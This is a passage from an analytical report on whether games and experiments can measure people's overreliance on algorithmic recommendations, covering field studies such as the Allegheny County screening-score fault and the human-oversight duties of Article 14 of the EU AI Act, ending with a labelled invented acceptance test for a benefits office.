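It is more telling when a participant identified the target as an ally for the second time and fired anyway after the robot had insisted it was an enemy. Caution about killing can't explain that choice, although the robot's last comment could have changed the participant's mind, or the mouse could have slipped. The researchers have published their data, so others could compare how often people fired in these cases with how often they fired when the robot agreed that the target was an ally and the participant was equally confident.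 If people fired more often when the robot had called the target an enemy, that would be some evidence of reluctance. To rule out a late change of mind, a new version of the game would have to ask for the identification after the robot's last comment.

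## Whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour at work

Simulations of military decisions gave contradictory results, and even consistent results would not show whether people treat advice the same way at work. A player who accepts a bad recommendation loses points, while a child-protection worker who accepts one may leave a child in danger and will have to explain the decision to a supervisor.

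How much a game has to get right depends on what an agency wants to predict. The agency may want to know what share of wrong recommendations its staff will follow. It may only want to know whether requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides would increase that share, or which staff need more training. A game could give a very inaccurate estimate of the share and still correctly predict the effect of the approval rule.

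### Four kinds of validity

Around 1970, Raser proposed four tests of whether a game is a valid model of something outside it. Suppose researchers build a game for workers at a child-protection hotline, who use a risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate.

*Psychological realism* means players find the game real enough to approach it as they would the real situation. The hotline game lacks it if players think of each family as a puzzle with a planted trick.

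A game has *structural validity* if its parts, and the relations between them, match those of the real situation. If real workers can open a family's records but players see only the score and a summary of the call, the game leaves out the private information that workers would use to override a wrong score.

A game has *process validity* if its events unfold as they do in reality. Real calls arrive while other work is waiting, and a worker may never learn how a case turned out. Players who see the right answer after every call learn how accurate the score is much faster than they would on the job.

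*Predictive validity* means that results from the game match what happens outside it. The other three kinds of validity are reasons to expect a match, but only a comparison with real decisions can show whether there is one.

Van Lankveld, Sehic and colleagues (2016) write in *Assessing Gaming Simulation Validity for Training Traffic Controllers* that training games need only the first three of the four kinds of validity that research games need. They tested those three with 22 Dutch train traffic controllers, who spent an hour routing simulated trains through Utrecht station under a planned layout that removed 66 of its 250 track switches. The controllers then answered 18 questions about how well the game matched their task and workplace, and their answers suggested medium to good validity. The game had no working telephone and no drivers to talk to, yet the controllers still rated it this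 way, so van Lankveld and colleagues conclude that a valid game need not copy the workplace in every detail.

That is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but the only evidence is players' opinions. Controllers are better at judging whether a screen looks right than whether they would make the same decisions at work, especially on a track layout that didn't exist yet.

Players' opinions are more useful for finding out what a game has left out. *The Debriefing of Research Games*, by van den Hoogen, Lo and Meijer, proposes a discussion after the game about what happened, whether it resembled real life, and what would have followed from a different early decision. A hotline worker might say that at work they would have phoned the child's school before deciding. The designers would then know that the game only let players follow the score or override it, when real workers have a third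 option.

Direct tests of whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour at work are harder to find. In *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection with Games*, Gundry and Deterding (2019) found little systematic research on how behaviour in games relates to behaviour outside them. They cite close correlations between performance in games and traits such as fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But a game that measures reasoning ability may not measure how readily people contradict an algorithm's recommendation.

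### Long runs of similar trials

Many experiments ask participants to make dozens of nearly identical decisions in one sitting. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues list seven earlier studies that found overreliance, each with 20 to 50 tasks. They suspected that the tedium of these experiments had made participants careless and so caused some of the overreliance.

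The researchers had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A prediction from a statistical model appeared above each biography. One group did all 50 in a single session, while the other did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, using links sent over WhatsApp. Some participants in each group also saw an explanation highlighting the words that had influenced the prediction. Exactly one prediction in every block of five was wrong, so the researchers could track overreliance from block to block.

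In the single-session group, overreliance rose from about 47 percent in the first block to 60 percent in the last, according to the researchers' fitted trend. The time participants spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. They also agreed more often with the model's predictions overall, and most of those predictions were right. If they had been tired and guessing among the five occupations, they would have agreed with the model less often, so they were probably relying on it more.

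Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help. Overreliance also rose among the short-session participants who saw explanations, though it fell slightly among those who saw none. One analysis found significantly more overreliance in the short-session group, but it treated each block's average as a separate observation, when all ten averages in each condition came from the same dozen or so people. When the researchers compared participants instead, they found no significant differences between the conditions, though with so few people they could easily have missed a large one.

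Zhang and colleagues leave the cause unresolved. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been as tedious as the long one. People may also come to trust any system more as they use it, however the work is divided.

Tedium still seems to explain only part of the overreliance. Participants followed nearly half of the wrong predictions in the first block of five tasks, before they had much time to get bored. Some would have made the same mistake without the model, but nobody recorded their first answers, so we can't tell how many. On the fitted trend, average overreliance across all 50 tasks is only about 7 percentage points higher than in the first block.

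A long series of tasks can be realistic, since people who screen calls or read scans all day make many similar decisions. For that kind of work, a game of only five tasks could be misleading. Researchers should choose a length that resembles the job and report overreliance for each block of tasks, so that readers can see whether it changes.

### Participants with no reason to check

Crowdworkers paid a fixed amount per task earn more per hour by finishing quickly. Checking a recommendation takes time, and there may be no penalty for following a wrong one. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that this incentive explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. Among the studies they reviewed, they count nine that found the bias and four that did not.

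| Participants and task | Number of studies | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with no stake in the task or knowledge of it | 5 | Found |
| People with relevant expertise, on a task outside their usual work | 2 | Found |
| People with relevant expertise, on a task from their own work | 3 | Found, but much weaker |
| People with relevant expertise, on a task from their own work | 4 | Not found |

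The review's list of nine studies that found automation bias includes one study twice, and the rows for such studies add up to ten. The pattern doesn't depend on the exact count. All seven studies in the first two rows found automation bias, while the seven that tested experts on their own kind of task found weak evidence of it or none.

One crowdwork task was to predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Other participants included medical students who labelled medical articles by topic. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that a major cause of automation bias in these studies may be that participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

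But experts on their own tasks also know more. A crowd worker who follows a bad prediction about reoffending may care a great deal and still be unable to tell that it is bad. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something already in front of them. Expertise, incentives and difficulty all changed together, so comparing the studies can't show which of them mattered. The review found only one study that reported how complex its task was, so readers can't adjust for difficulty.

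The count also includes studies that found no automation bias as evidence against it, although a small study can miss a real effect. Professionals can show this bias too, as the pilots in the simulated engine fire did. Still, the rate of overreliance among crowd workers on an unfamiliar task is a poor estimate of the rate among nurses or judges, and is more likely to be too high than too low.

To find out why professionals rely too much on algorithmic advice in an unfamiliar task, researchers could give the same professionals one task from their own work and one that is new to them, and randomly vary the reward for accuracy in both. If a larger reward removed most of the overreliance on advice in the new task, weak incentives would be the better explanation. If it made little difference, the professionals probably couldn't tell when the advice was wrong.

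### Rare errors, pretended harm and absent colleagues

Some differences between games and work make people seem more careful in a game than they would be at work. Errors are far more common in most games than in a deployed system that may go weeks without an obvious mistake. Frequent errors give players a reason to keep checking the recommendations, so this difference would make overreliance look less common than it is at work.

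Errors at work may also cluster. A faulty database can corrupt hundreds of recommendations in the same way, while most games scatter unrelated errors across trials. A worker who recognises the pattern can catch many errors at once, but one who doesn't will keep missing them. These games can't measure how quickly people recognise such a pattern.

The harm in a game is not real. As Gundry and Deterding put it, "the virtual lion doesn't really bite". Liel and Zalmanson's results suggest that low stakes may exaggerate deference to an algorithm, but low stakes may also hide deference that comes from fear of blame.

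The absence of colleagues and superiors could also either raise or lower overreliance. Earlier research has found that people who have to account for their decisions show less automation bias, perhaps because they check more carefully. But a player who answers to nobody has no reputation to protect, and so lacks one of the main reasons a worker might have for following a recommendation they think is wrong. A game without a supervisor could therefore exaggerate inattention and hide reluctance to override the algorithm. These two errors might cancel out, so that the total rate of overreliance matches the rate at work only by coincidence.

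Participants may also guess what the experiment is about. Gundry and Deterding describe how people take on the role of a good participant and act in ways they hope will help the researcher. In a recommendation game, it isn't obvious what would help. A participant who thinks the researchers are proud of their AI may follow it to please them. One who reads that the AI "may sometimes be wrong" may decide that the point is to catch errors, and check far more often than they would at work. Researchers could get some idea of how much these guesses affect behaviour by asking participants at the end what they thought was expected and comparing those who guessed differently.

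These distortions work against each other, so researchers can't safely correct a game's result by assuming that workers are always more careful than players, or always less careful.

### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

In Allegheny County, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the score for the risk of a child being placed outside the home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker could decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

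The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some of the tool's database queries to wrongly return zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with those the tool should have given. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those that workers were legally required to investigate.

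Workers investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They declined to investigate the other 43 percent of the wrongly labelled reports, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When they investigated, the agency provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15 percent of the others. Workers showed a similar ability to notice scores that were too high, but only in the highest range.

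De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers could still see the original records, including a family's history with child welfare services, even when the score did not reflect them. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Their study is strong evidence that trained people making serious decisions don't simply follow whatever a system displays, and a game could not provide that evidence.

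It's unclear how much harm the wrong labels did. Workers investigated about 45 percent of all reports and 57 percent of the wrongly labelled ones, but this difference doesn't measure the label's effect. Most of the scoring errors were small, so many of the wrongly labelled families were probably at fairly high risk anyway. We can't tell from the records how many of these reports workers would have investigated without the label.

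Two of the findings are also hard to reconcile. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, which suggests that the display made no difference. But they investigated 58 percent of such reports before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards, with a sharp rise in the month it was introduced. If the display had no effect, something else about the tool's arrival must have caused the rise. Perhaps workers began to read the records more carefully.

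Alternatively, the display may have had an effect that the fault concealed. The fault replaced entries in families' records with zeros, so it could lower a family's score only if the record held something to erase. If those families were also more worrying in ways that workers could see or hear, workers would have investigated them often despite the low scores. If the errors had been random, families with wrong scores would have been as worrying as those with right ones, and comparing the two groups would have isolated the effect of the display.

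It is also harder to establish that a score was wrong at work than in a game. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the score the tool should have given as the correct one, but that score is itself a prediction. It leaves out some of the reasons for deciding whether to investigate, such as what the caller said and whether the family has had a recent investigation. A worker who declined to investigate a correctly scored report may therefore have been right. The agency learns most about the families it investigates, so nobody can check many of the decisions not to investigate.

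The records also don't show whether workers who investigated a wrongly labelled report believed the label or were reluctant to override it, because they don't include the workers' own estimates of the risk.

### College advisers and what they learned in meetings

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied a trial at Georgia State University that randomly assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisers who used an early-warning system, and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, the first group's average grade was 0.16 points higher than the second's, and they had earned about six more credits.

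Random assignment shows that the programme as a whole helped these students, but not whether the algorithm contributed. Students in the programme also got more intensive advising and regular reviews of their degree plans, and nobody randomly assigned the algorithm's warnings or the advisers' responses to them. None of the other ten institutions in the trial found a significant benefit, so the result may depend heavily on how Georgia State ran the programme.

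The researchers also had no access to the university's past risk scores, so they couldn't tell which students the algorithm had flagged or calculate how often advisers followed or overrode it. Instead, they asked whether advisers had used information missing from the students' administrative records. One adviser, for example, learned that a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, and helped plan a timetable with classrooms close together.

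The researchers tested statistically for signs of such information. They paired students with nearly identical records, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions within randomly chosen pairs. If the advisers' choices had no connection with the students' results beyond what was in the records, the real data should look much like the swapped versions. For five of the 20 types of action that advisers could log, the real data showed a closer connection between actions and results than the swapped versions did.

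These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the analysis, so Schechtman and colleagues describe about two thirds of the advisers' actions as potentially "expertly targeted". This count is generous because the test applies to each type of action as a whole, and a type can pass even if advisers used special knowledge in only some cases.

Advisers' actions can also be associated with results for reasons other than expertise. Three of the five types of action, including advice to correct a timetable, were associated with worse results. Advisers may have been helping students they knew were in trouble, or the advice may have done harm. Recommending a timetable was associated with staying enrolled, but students who plan to stay are more likely to ask for one. Schechtman and colleagues prove that these possibilities can produce exactly the same data. Without further assumptions, therefore,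 no amount of data on students' records, advisers' actions and results can establish that advisers have expertise.

The advisers' notes often mention money problems, personal circumstances and other facts that a database would lack, which makes it plausible that advisers were using their own information. But the notes can't fully make up for another weakness in the test, which matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled. If the early-warning system also used later grades, an adviser who only followed an alert about failing grades could appear to have special knowledge.

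### The case for games

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study a fault in Allegheny County's scores only because it occurred by accident and the county was open about it. Researchers can't ethically give wrong scores on purpose to workers who handle real reports of child abuse. In a game, they can introduce as many errors as they need without endangering anyone.

They can also know the right answer, as in the card game. In Allegheny, the best available standard for the right answer was another prediction, and at Georgia State even the recommendations were missing.

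The greatest advantage of a game is that researchers can vary possible causes separately. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the call workers did well, including their access to the original records and their experience from before the tool. They also wonder whether explaining each score would have helped workers notice the fault or discouraged them from opening the records. In the field, nearly all the workers had the same access and none saw an explanation. A game could give some players the records and others only the score, and show explanations to half of each group. If players were assigned at random, any difference in overrides between the groups would come from these changes or from chance.

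It is hard to change one feature of a game without changing others. Gundry and Deterding discuss an experiment on violence in which some players of a racing game earned rewards for destroying their opponents' cars, while others could not destroy them. The first group's game was more violent, but also more competitive, because those players had to survive as well as win. Removing the records from a hotline game would likewise make every decision quicker, and perhaps duller. A pilot study should therefore measure time and effort as well as overrides, so that the researchers notice such side effects before the main experiment.

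Games and field records are most useful together. The Allegheny data suggest that access to the original records matters. A game could test whether it does, and changing that access in a real workplace could then show whether the effect is large enough to be important in practice.

### Checks on a game's predictions

The first check is to recruit people who do the work and give them their usual decisions and information. Running the same game with crowd workers would show how much the choice of participants matters. If both groups respond the same way to a change in the display, researchers could test similar changes on crowd workers, who are cheaper to recruit. They would still need professionals to estimate how often professionals miss errors.

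The second check is to make errors rare. At a realistic error rate, many players would never see one, so it is more efficient to give each player a single wrong recommendation at a random point after a long run of right ones. If 40 percent of 400 players follow the wrong recommendation, the margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points. Adding a comparison group that sees frequent errors would show how much the error rate affects the result.

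A second task can show whether the game measures something about the person. If players who often follow wrong advice about hotline calls also do so when they judge loan applications, the tendency is more likely to carry over to work. The correlation between the two tasks will look weaker than it is, because a few decisions measure a person's tendency poorly. If each player meets m wrong recommendations, and two of the same person's decisions have a correlation of r, then

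reliability = m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in task 1 × reliability in task 2)

If each task has four wrong recommendations and r is 0.3, the reliability of each score is about 0.63, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32. It would appear as about 0.42 with 12 wrong recommendations in each task, and as 0.15 with only one. Researchers therefore can't use a game with a single rare error to identify which people are most deferential. Those who want to study both responses to a rare error and differences between people should run two versions of the game.

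The most demanding check is for researchers to register a prediction publicly before anyone sees the field data. Otherwise they can too easily find some resemblance afterwards. If a county plans to require a supervisor's approval for overrides, researchers could test the same rule in a game and register a prediction such as "the share of wrongly flagged reports that workers investigate will rise by 5 to 15 percentage points". They should also say which reports will count as wrongly flagged and what result would show that the game had failed to predict behaviour at work.

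The county could find the wrong recommendations in the field by recalculating old scores, as it could after the fault in Allegheny, or by having experienced workers review a random sample of cases without seeing the scores. It should introduce the new rule in some randomly chosen offices first, so that a general change in caseload isn't mistaken for an effect of the rule. It should then compare the game's prediction with simpler ones, such as the supervisors' estimate or a forecast of no change. The county has little reason to pay for a game if the supervisors' estimate is just as accurate.

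## Using a game to test human oversight

Supervisors in one county can decide whether a game is worth paying for. Companies that sell AI systems in the European Union may soon need the kind of evidence a game provides, because the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

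- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, the rules also require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

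None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

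One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. Providers therefore still have no official standard for showing that oversight is effective.

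The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it binds only the provider, although the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls many causes of the bias, such as motivation and the organisation of the work. The deployer's duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. They also expect the bias to be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

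A game avoids that last difficulty by using cases with known answers. It can also test whether caseworkers who know about automation bias still follow wrong recommendations, and whether those with full authority to override a recommendation are reluctant to do so. The wording of Article 14 leaves both questions open.

### A checklist or an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check compliance. With a checklist, the auditor would confirm that someone has told the overseers about their tendency to trust AI too much, that they have had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. With an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions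 that should be overridden. Researchers could also compare several oversight arrangements and choose the best.

Checklists are cheap, and companies already use them for other rules. But an organisation could tick every box while its staff approve whatever the system recommends. It's also hard to know where the list should end, because it could cover the overseers' skills, the length of their shifts and much else, at any level of detail.

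An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it costs far more and requires people who know how to run one. Its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear whether the organisation must repeat it after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues add that reliable conclusions often take several studies.

Neither an auditor nor an experimenter can look up the right answer on fairness, because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that its own was the best available. Small firms without a compliance department might avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

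Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would miss an organisation that meets every item on the checklist but whose staff never override the algorithm. It would be safer to use a checklist for every system and add an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

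An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, went further and recommended that the assessment a high-risk system must pass before sale include randomised controlled trials of whether people can use its good advice and reject its bad advice. It said that nobody should use the system in that form if the trials showed biases that oversight could not prevent. Article 14 as adopted contains no such requirement.

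The proposal to test human oversight before sale is attractive, since regulators wouldn't accept a drug based on a checklist. But such a trial would test the overseers, workload and instructions that the provider chose. A hospital or benefits office that bought the system might have busier staff and stricter supervisors. A deployer would therefore need its own, smaller test. A game is well suited to this because it can reuse the provider's cases with the deployer's staff.

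### Oversight of a discriminatory system

The European Commission has run a large experiment of roughly this kind. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly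 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to see recommendations from a fair model and 477 to see those from a generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid. Those who saw a generic model's recommendations read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and they could see how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

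The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic recommendations, and their oversight did not prevent the generic models' discrimination. The fair models reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people overrode the fair recommendations to suit such preferences. Overriding can therefore introduce discrimination as well as remove it, which is a good reason for a test to count detrimental overrides.

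The overseers followed the two systems equally, but they may not have followed either often. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that ran the study, reported in an earlier account that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both descriptions can be right, since advice that people mostly ignore can still tip some close choices towards men. But the result is weak evidence that the professionals deferred to the machine, and better evidence that a warning about discrimination did not change how they treated it.

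The payments may explain part of this. On applicants left out of the training, the generic models were right about 91 to 92 percent of the time and the fair ones 84.5 percent, though these figures may be too high because the researchers did not keep a separate set of applicants for a final test. Professionals who wanted to earn more therefore had some reason to follow the generic model, and the payments did not reward fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override recommendations.

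The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these professionals were unable to recognise discrimination or unwilling to give up performance to prevent it. A deployer needs to know which, because training might help with the first problem but would do little about the second. Researchers could find out by including pairs of applicants who are identical except for gender. Neither applicant in such a pair is better, so choosing fairly doesn't reduce a participant's earnings. If people still followed a recommendation to hire the man, the wish to earn more could not easily explain it. These pairs would also reduce the difficulty about right answers that Langer and colleagues raise, because consistently preferring the men in them is discriminatory whichever applicant the researchers think best.

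### The option to adjust a recommendation

Letting people change a system's output is the simplest form of oversight. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, Oxford Law Blogs) describes an experiment on how this option affects accuracy and people's use of an algorithm. In 2021, the experimenters asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters had matched the two estimates to be nearly identical, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

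When students had to accept the algorithm's estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. When they could adjust the estimate, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they tended to change it less.

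Whether this is a good bargain depends on what people would use instead of the algorithm. In the experiment the alternative was just as accurate, so the extra uptake brought no benefit. If the alternative is worse, extra uptake has some value. Suppose that 73 percent of people use the algorithm when they can adjust it and 66 percent when they can't, and that no one adjusts the alternative. The option to adjust then improves average accuracy only if

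loss from adjusting < (7/73) × the algorithm's advantage over the alternative

The adjustments therefore cancel the benefit if they remove more than about a tenth of the algorithm's advantage. If the algorithm's estimates are typically 10 percentiles closer to the truth than the alternative, that limit is about one percentile of added error.

The students had little information of their own to help them spot a bad estimate. A short profile may also mislead a person and a model in the same direction, which would explain why the students left the largest errors uncorrected. Sele and Chugunova say the trade-off probably depends on the overseer's expertise and access to the algorithm's inputs. Their result is a good argument against letting people change an output without any evidence to guide them, but it applies much less to a doctor who can examine the patient.

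### Comparing safeguards

An organisation that doubts its overseers can try a safeguard, such as showing them a warning, requiring them to record their own answer first, or withholding uncertain recommendations. To test the safeguard, the organisation should randomly assign overseers to work with or without it, give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations, and compare corrective and detrimental overrides separately. A third group should work without any recommendations.

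Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments on warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants played doctors who had to say whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always those with the same narrow 60 to 40 split. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

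In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and some read neither. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two versions.

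| | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% ("20% wrong"); 20% ("80% correct") | not tested |
| Experiment 2 (198 people online) | 30% | 17% | not tested |
| Experiment 3 (243 people online) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate is better than stating the accuracy rate. The results favored the error rate, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without a warning, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials.

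The general warning probably helps somewhat. Its estimated benefit was 12 or 13 percentage points in the second experiment and 3 points in the third, but the third estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the two results are compatible. Combining them gives a benefit of about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. An organisation that had run only one of these experiments could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

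The warning did not make people noticeably worse on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. It also seems to have helped after the AI was switched off in the third experiment. People who had read the warning then made the AI's mistake on 15 percent of the kind of samples it had mislabelled, compared with 24 percent for those who had used the AI without the warning and 6 percent for those who had never used the AI.

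Averaged over all 60 samples in the third experiment, people working alone were right about 97 percent of the time, people with the AI about 94 percent, with or without the warning, and the AI alone 83 percent. An experimenter who compared only the two groups with AI would have recommended the warning, but the results from the group without AI suggest that the best safeguard for this task is not to use the AI.

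More than 80 percent of the people who used the AI in that experiment said afterwards that they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated its error rate at 19 or 20 percent, close to the true 17 percent, but they still accepted about a third of its wrong labels. Knowing that a system is fallible evidently isn't enough to catch its errors. Some participants may have thought a particular label was wrong and accepted it anyway, but the experimenters did not ask what they believed on each trial. The warning was also about the AI's errors. These experiments did not test people's awareness of their own tendency to over-rely, which is what Article 14 refers to.

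### Whether people can oversee at all

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that policies like Article 14 wrongly assume people can provide the oversight they require. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm when a decision is made. In Green's reading, the vast majority of the research suggests that people can't do this reliably.

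Green thinks the policies also do harm. If officials believe a person will catch the mistakes, they may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the decision, even if the caseworker had thirty seconds for each case and no access to the records, and nobody in that position could have found the error.

The evidence on performance is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Call workers in Allegheny County declined to investigate 43 percent of the reports that a fault had wrongly labelled as mandatory, and West Point cadets followed few of an AI's wrong identifications. In both cases, the system had missed or misread evidence that people could see and knew how to use. By contrast, The Parliament Magazine describes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after nearly 20 minutes in autonomous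 mode. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for any amount of training to have helped the operator prevent it. Other operators have successfully taken over when their cars got into danger.

So people's ability to oversee a system depends on the task, their authority to act, and the design of the system and the job. This is a fair reply to the claim that oversight can't work, but Green's objection to the policies still largely holds, because a law shouldn't presume that the conditions for effective oversight are met.

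Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Some algorithms would be rejected on other grounds, such as violating fundamental rights, however good the oversight. A game could supply part of the evidence, but a pass in an easy game would create the same false confidence that Green describes.

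### An invented acceptance test

An acceptance test is a trial that an arrangement must pass before an organisation uses it. The example below and all its numbers are invented.

A benefits office wants to use a system that recommends granting or refusing each claim. The office collects several hundred old claims for which experienced staff have established the right outcome, along with the system's recommendations. Each of 400 caseworkers decides 40 of these claims. The system is wrong on four of the 40, in line with its usual accuracy of 90 percent. Only half of the caseworkers see the recommendations. Someone other than the vendor chooses the wrong recommendations from mistakes the system has really made, because a vendor could make the test easy by choosing obvious ones.

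Before the test, the office sets three requirements. Caseworkers using the system must be more accurate than both caseworkers alone and the system alone. They must override at least 50 percent of wrong recommendations and at most 5 percent of right ones. To pass, a result must meet its requirement by more than its margin of error.

Both limits on overrides are necessary because, without the 5 percent maximum, caseworkers could meet the 50 percent minimum by overriding every recommendation. Caseworkers who just met both limits would correct the decision on 5 percent of all claims (half of the 10 percent where the recommendation is wrong) and introduce errors in 4.5 percent (a twentieth of the 90 percent where it is right), so they would still do slightly more good than harm.

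The office tests the system as the vendor supplies it. It then recruits another 200 caseworkers to test a second arrangement, in which they see the recommendation only after reading the file and recording a first decision.

| | Requirement | As supplied | After a first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of caseworkers alone | none | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the system alone | none | 90% | 90% |
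| Accuracy of caseworkers with the system | above 90% | 92.1% | 93.3% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | at least 50% | 30% (± 4.4) | 60% (± 4.7) |
| Right recommendations overridden | at most 5% | 1% (± 0.8) | 3% (± 1.3) |

(The margins assume a correlation of 0.3 between one person's decisions, as in the earlier example on scoring. The accuracy figures pass by more than their margins too.)

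The system as supplied passes on accuracy but fails on oversight. In 10,000 claims, caseworkers alone would make 2,000 mistakes, the system alone 1,000, and the two together 790. But 700 of those 790 are mistakes by the system that a caseworker approved. Suppose that caseworkers working alone correctly decided 70 percent of the 1,000 claims the system got wrong. Those who saw the recommendation correctly decided only 30 percent, so the system made people worse at the claims where the office was relying on them to catch its mistakes.

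The office may still be right to use the system, since 790 mistakes are better than 2,000, as long as the system stays as good as it was in the test. If a faulty update made it less accurate and caseworkers kept treating it the same way, they would do worse with it than without it once its accuracy fell below about 72 percent. In the second arrangement, that point would come at about 54 percent. The 700 approved mistakes might also mostly affect one group of claimants, which an average would not show.

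If caseworkers fail the test, the office may still be able to use the system, but it can't rely on them to catch wrong recommendations. It would have to protect claimants in other ways, for example by auditing a random sample of decisions and making appeals easy.

Setting the pass mark is a judgment about harm, and it need not be 50 percent. An office that wrongly refuses people money for food might require 80 percent and accept more detrimental overrides in return, especially if these mostly grant claims it should have refused. The office should set the pass mark before it sees the results.

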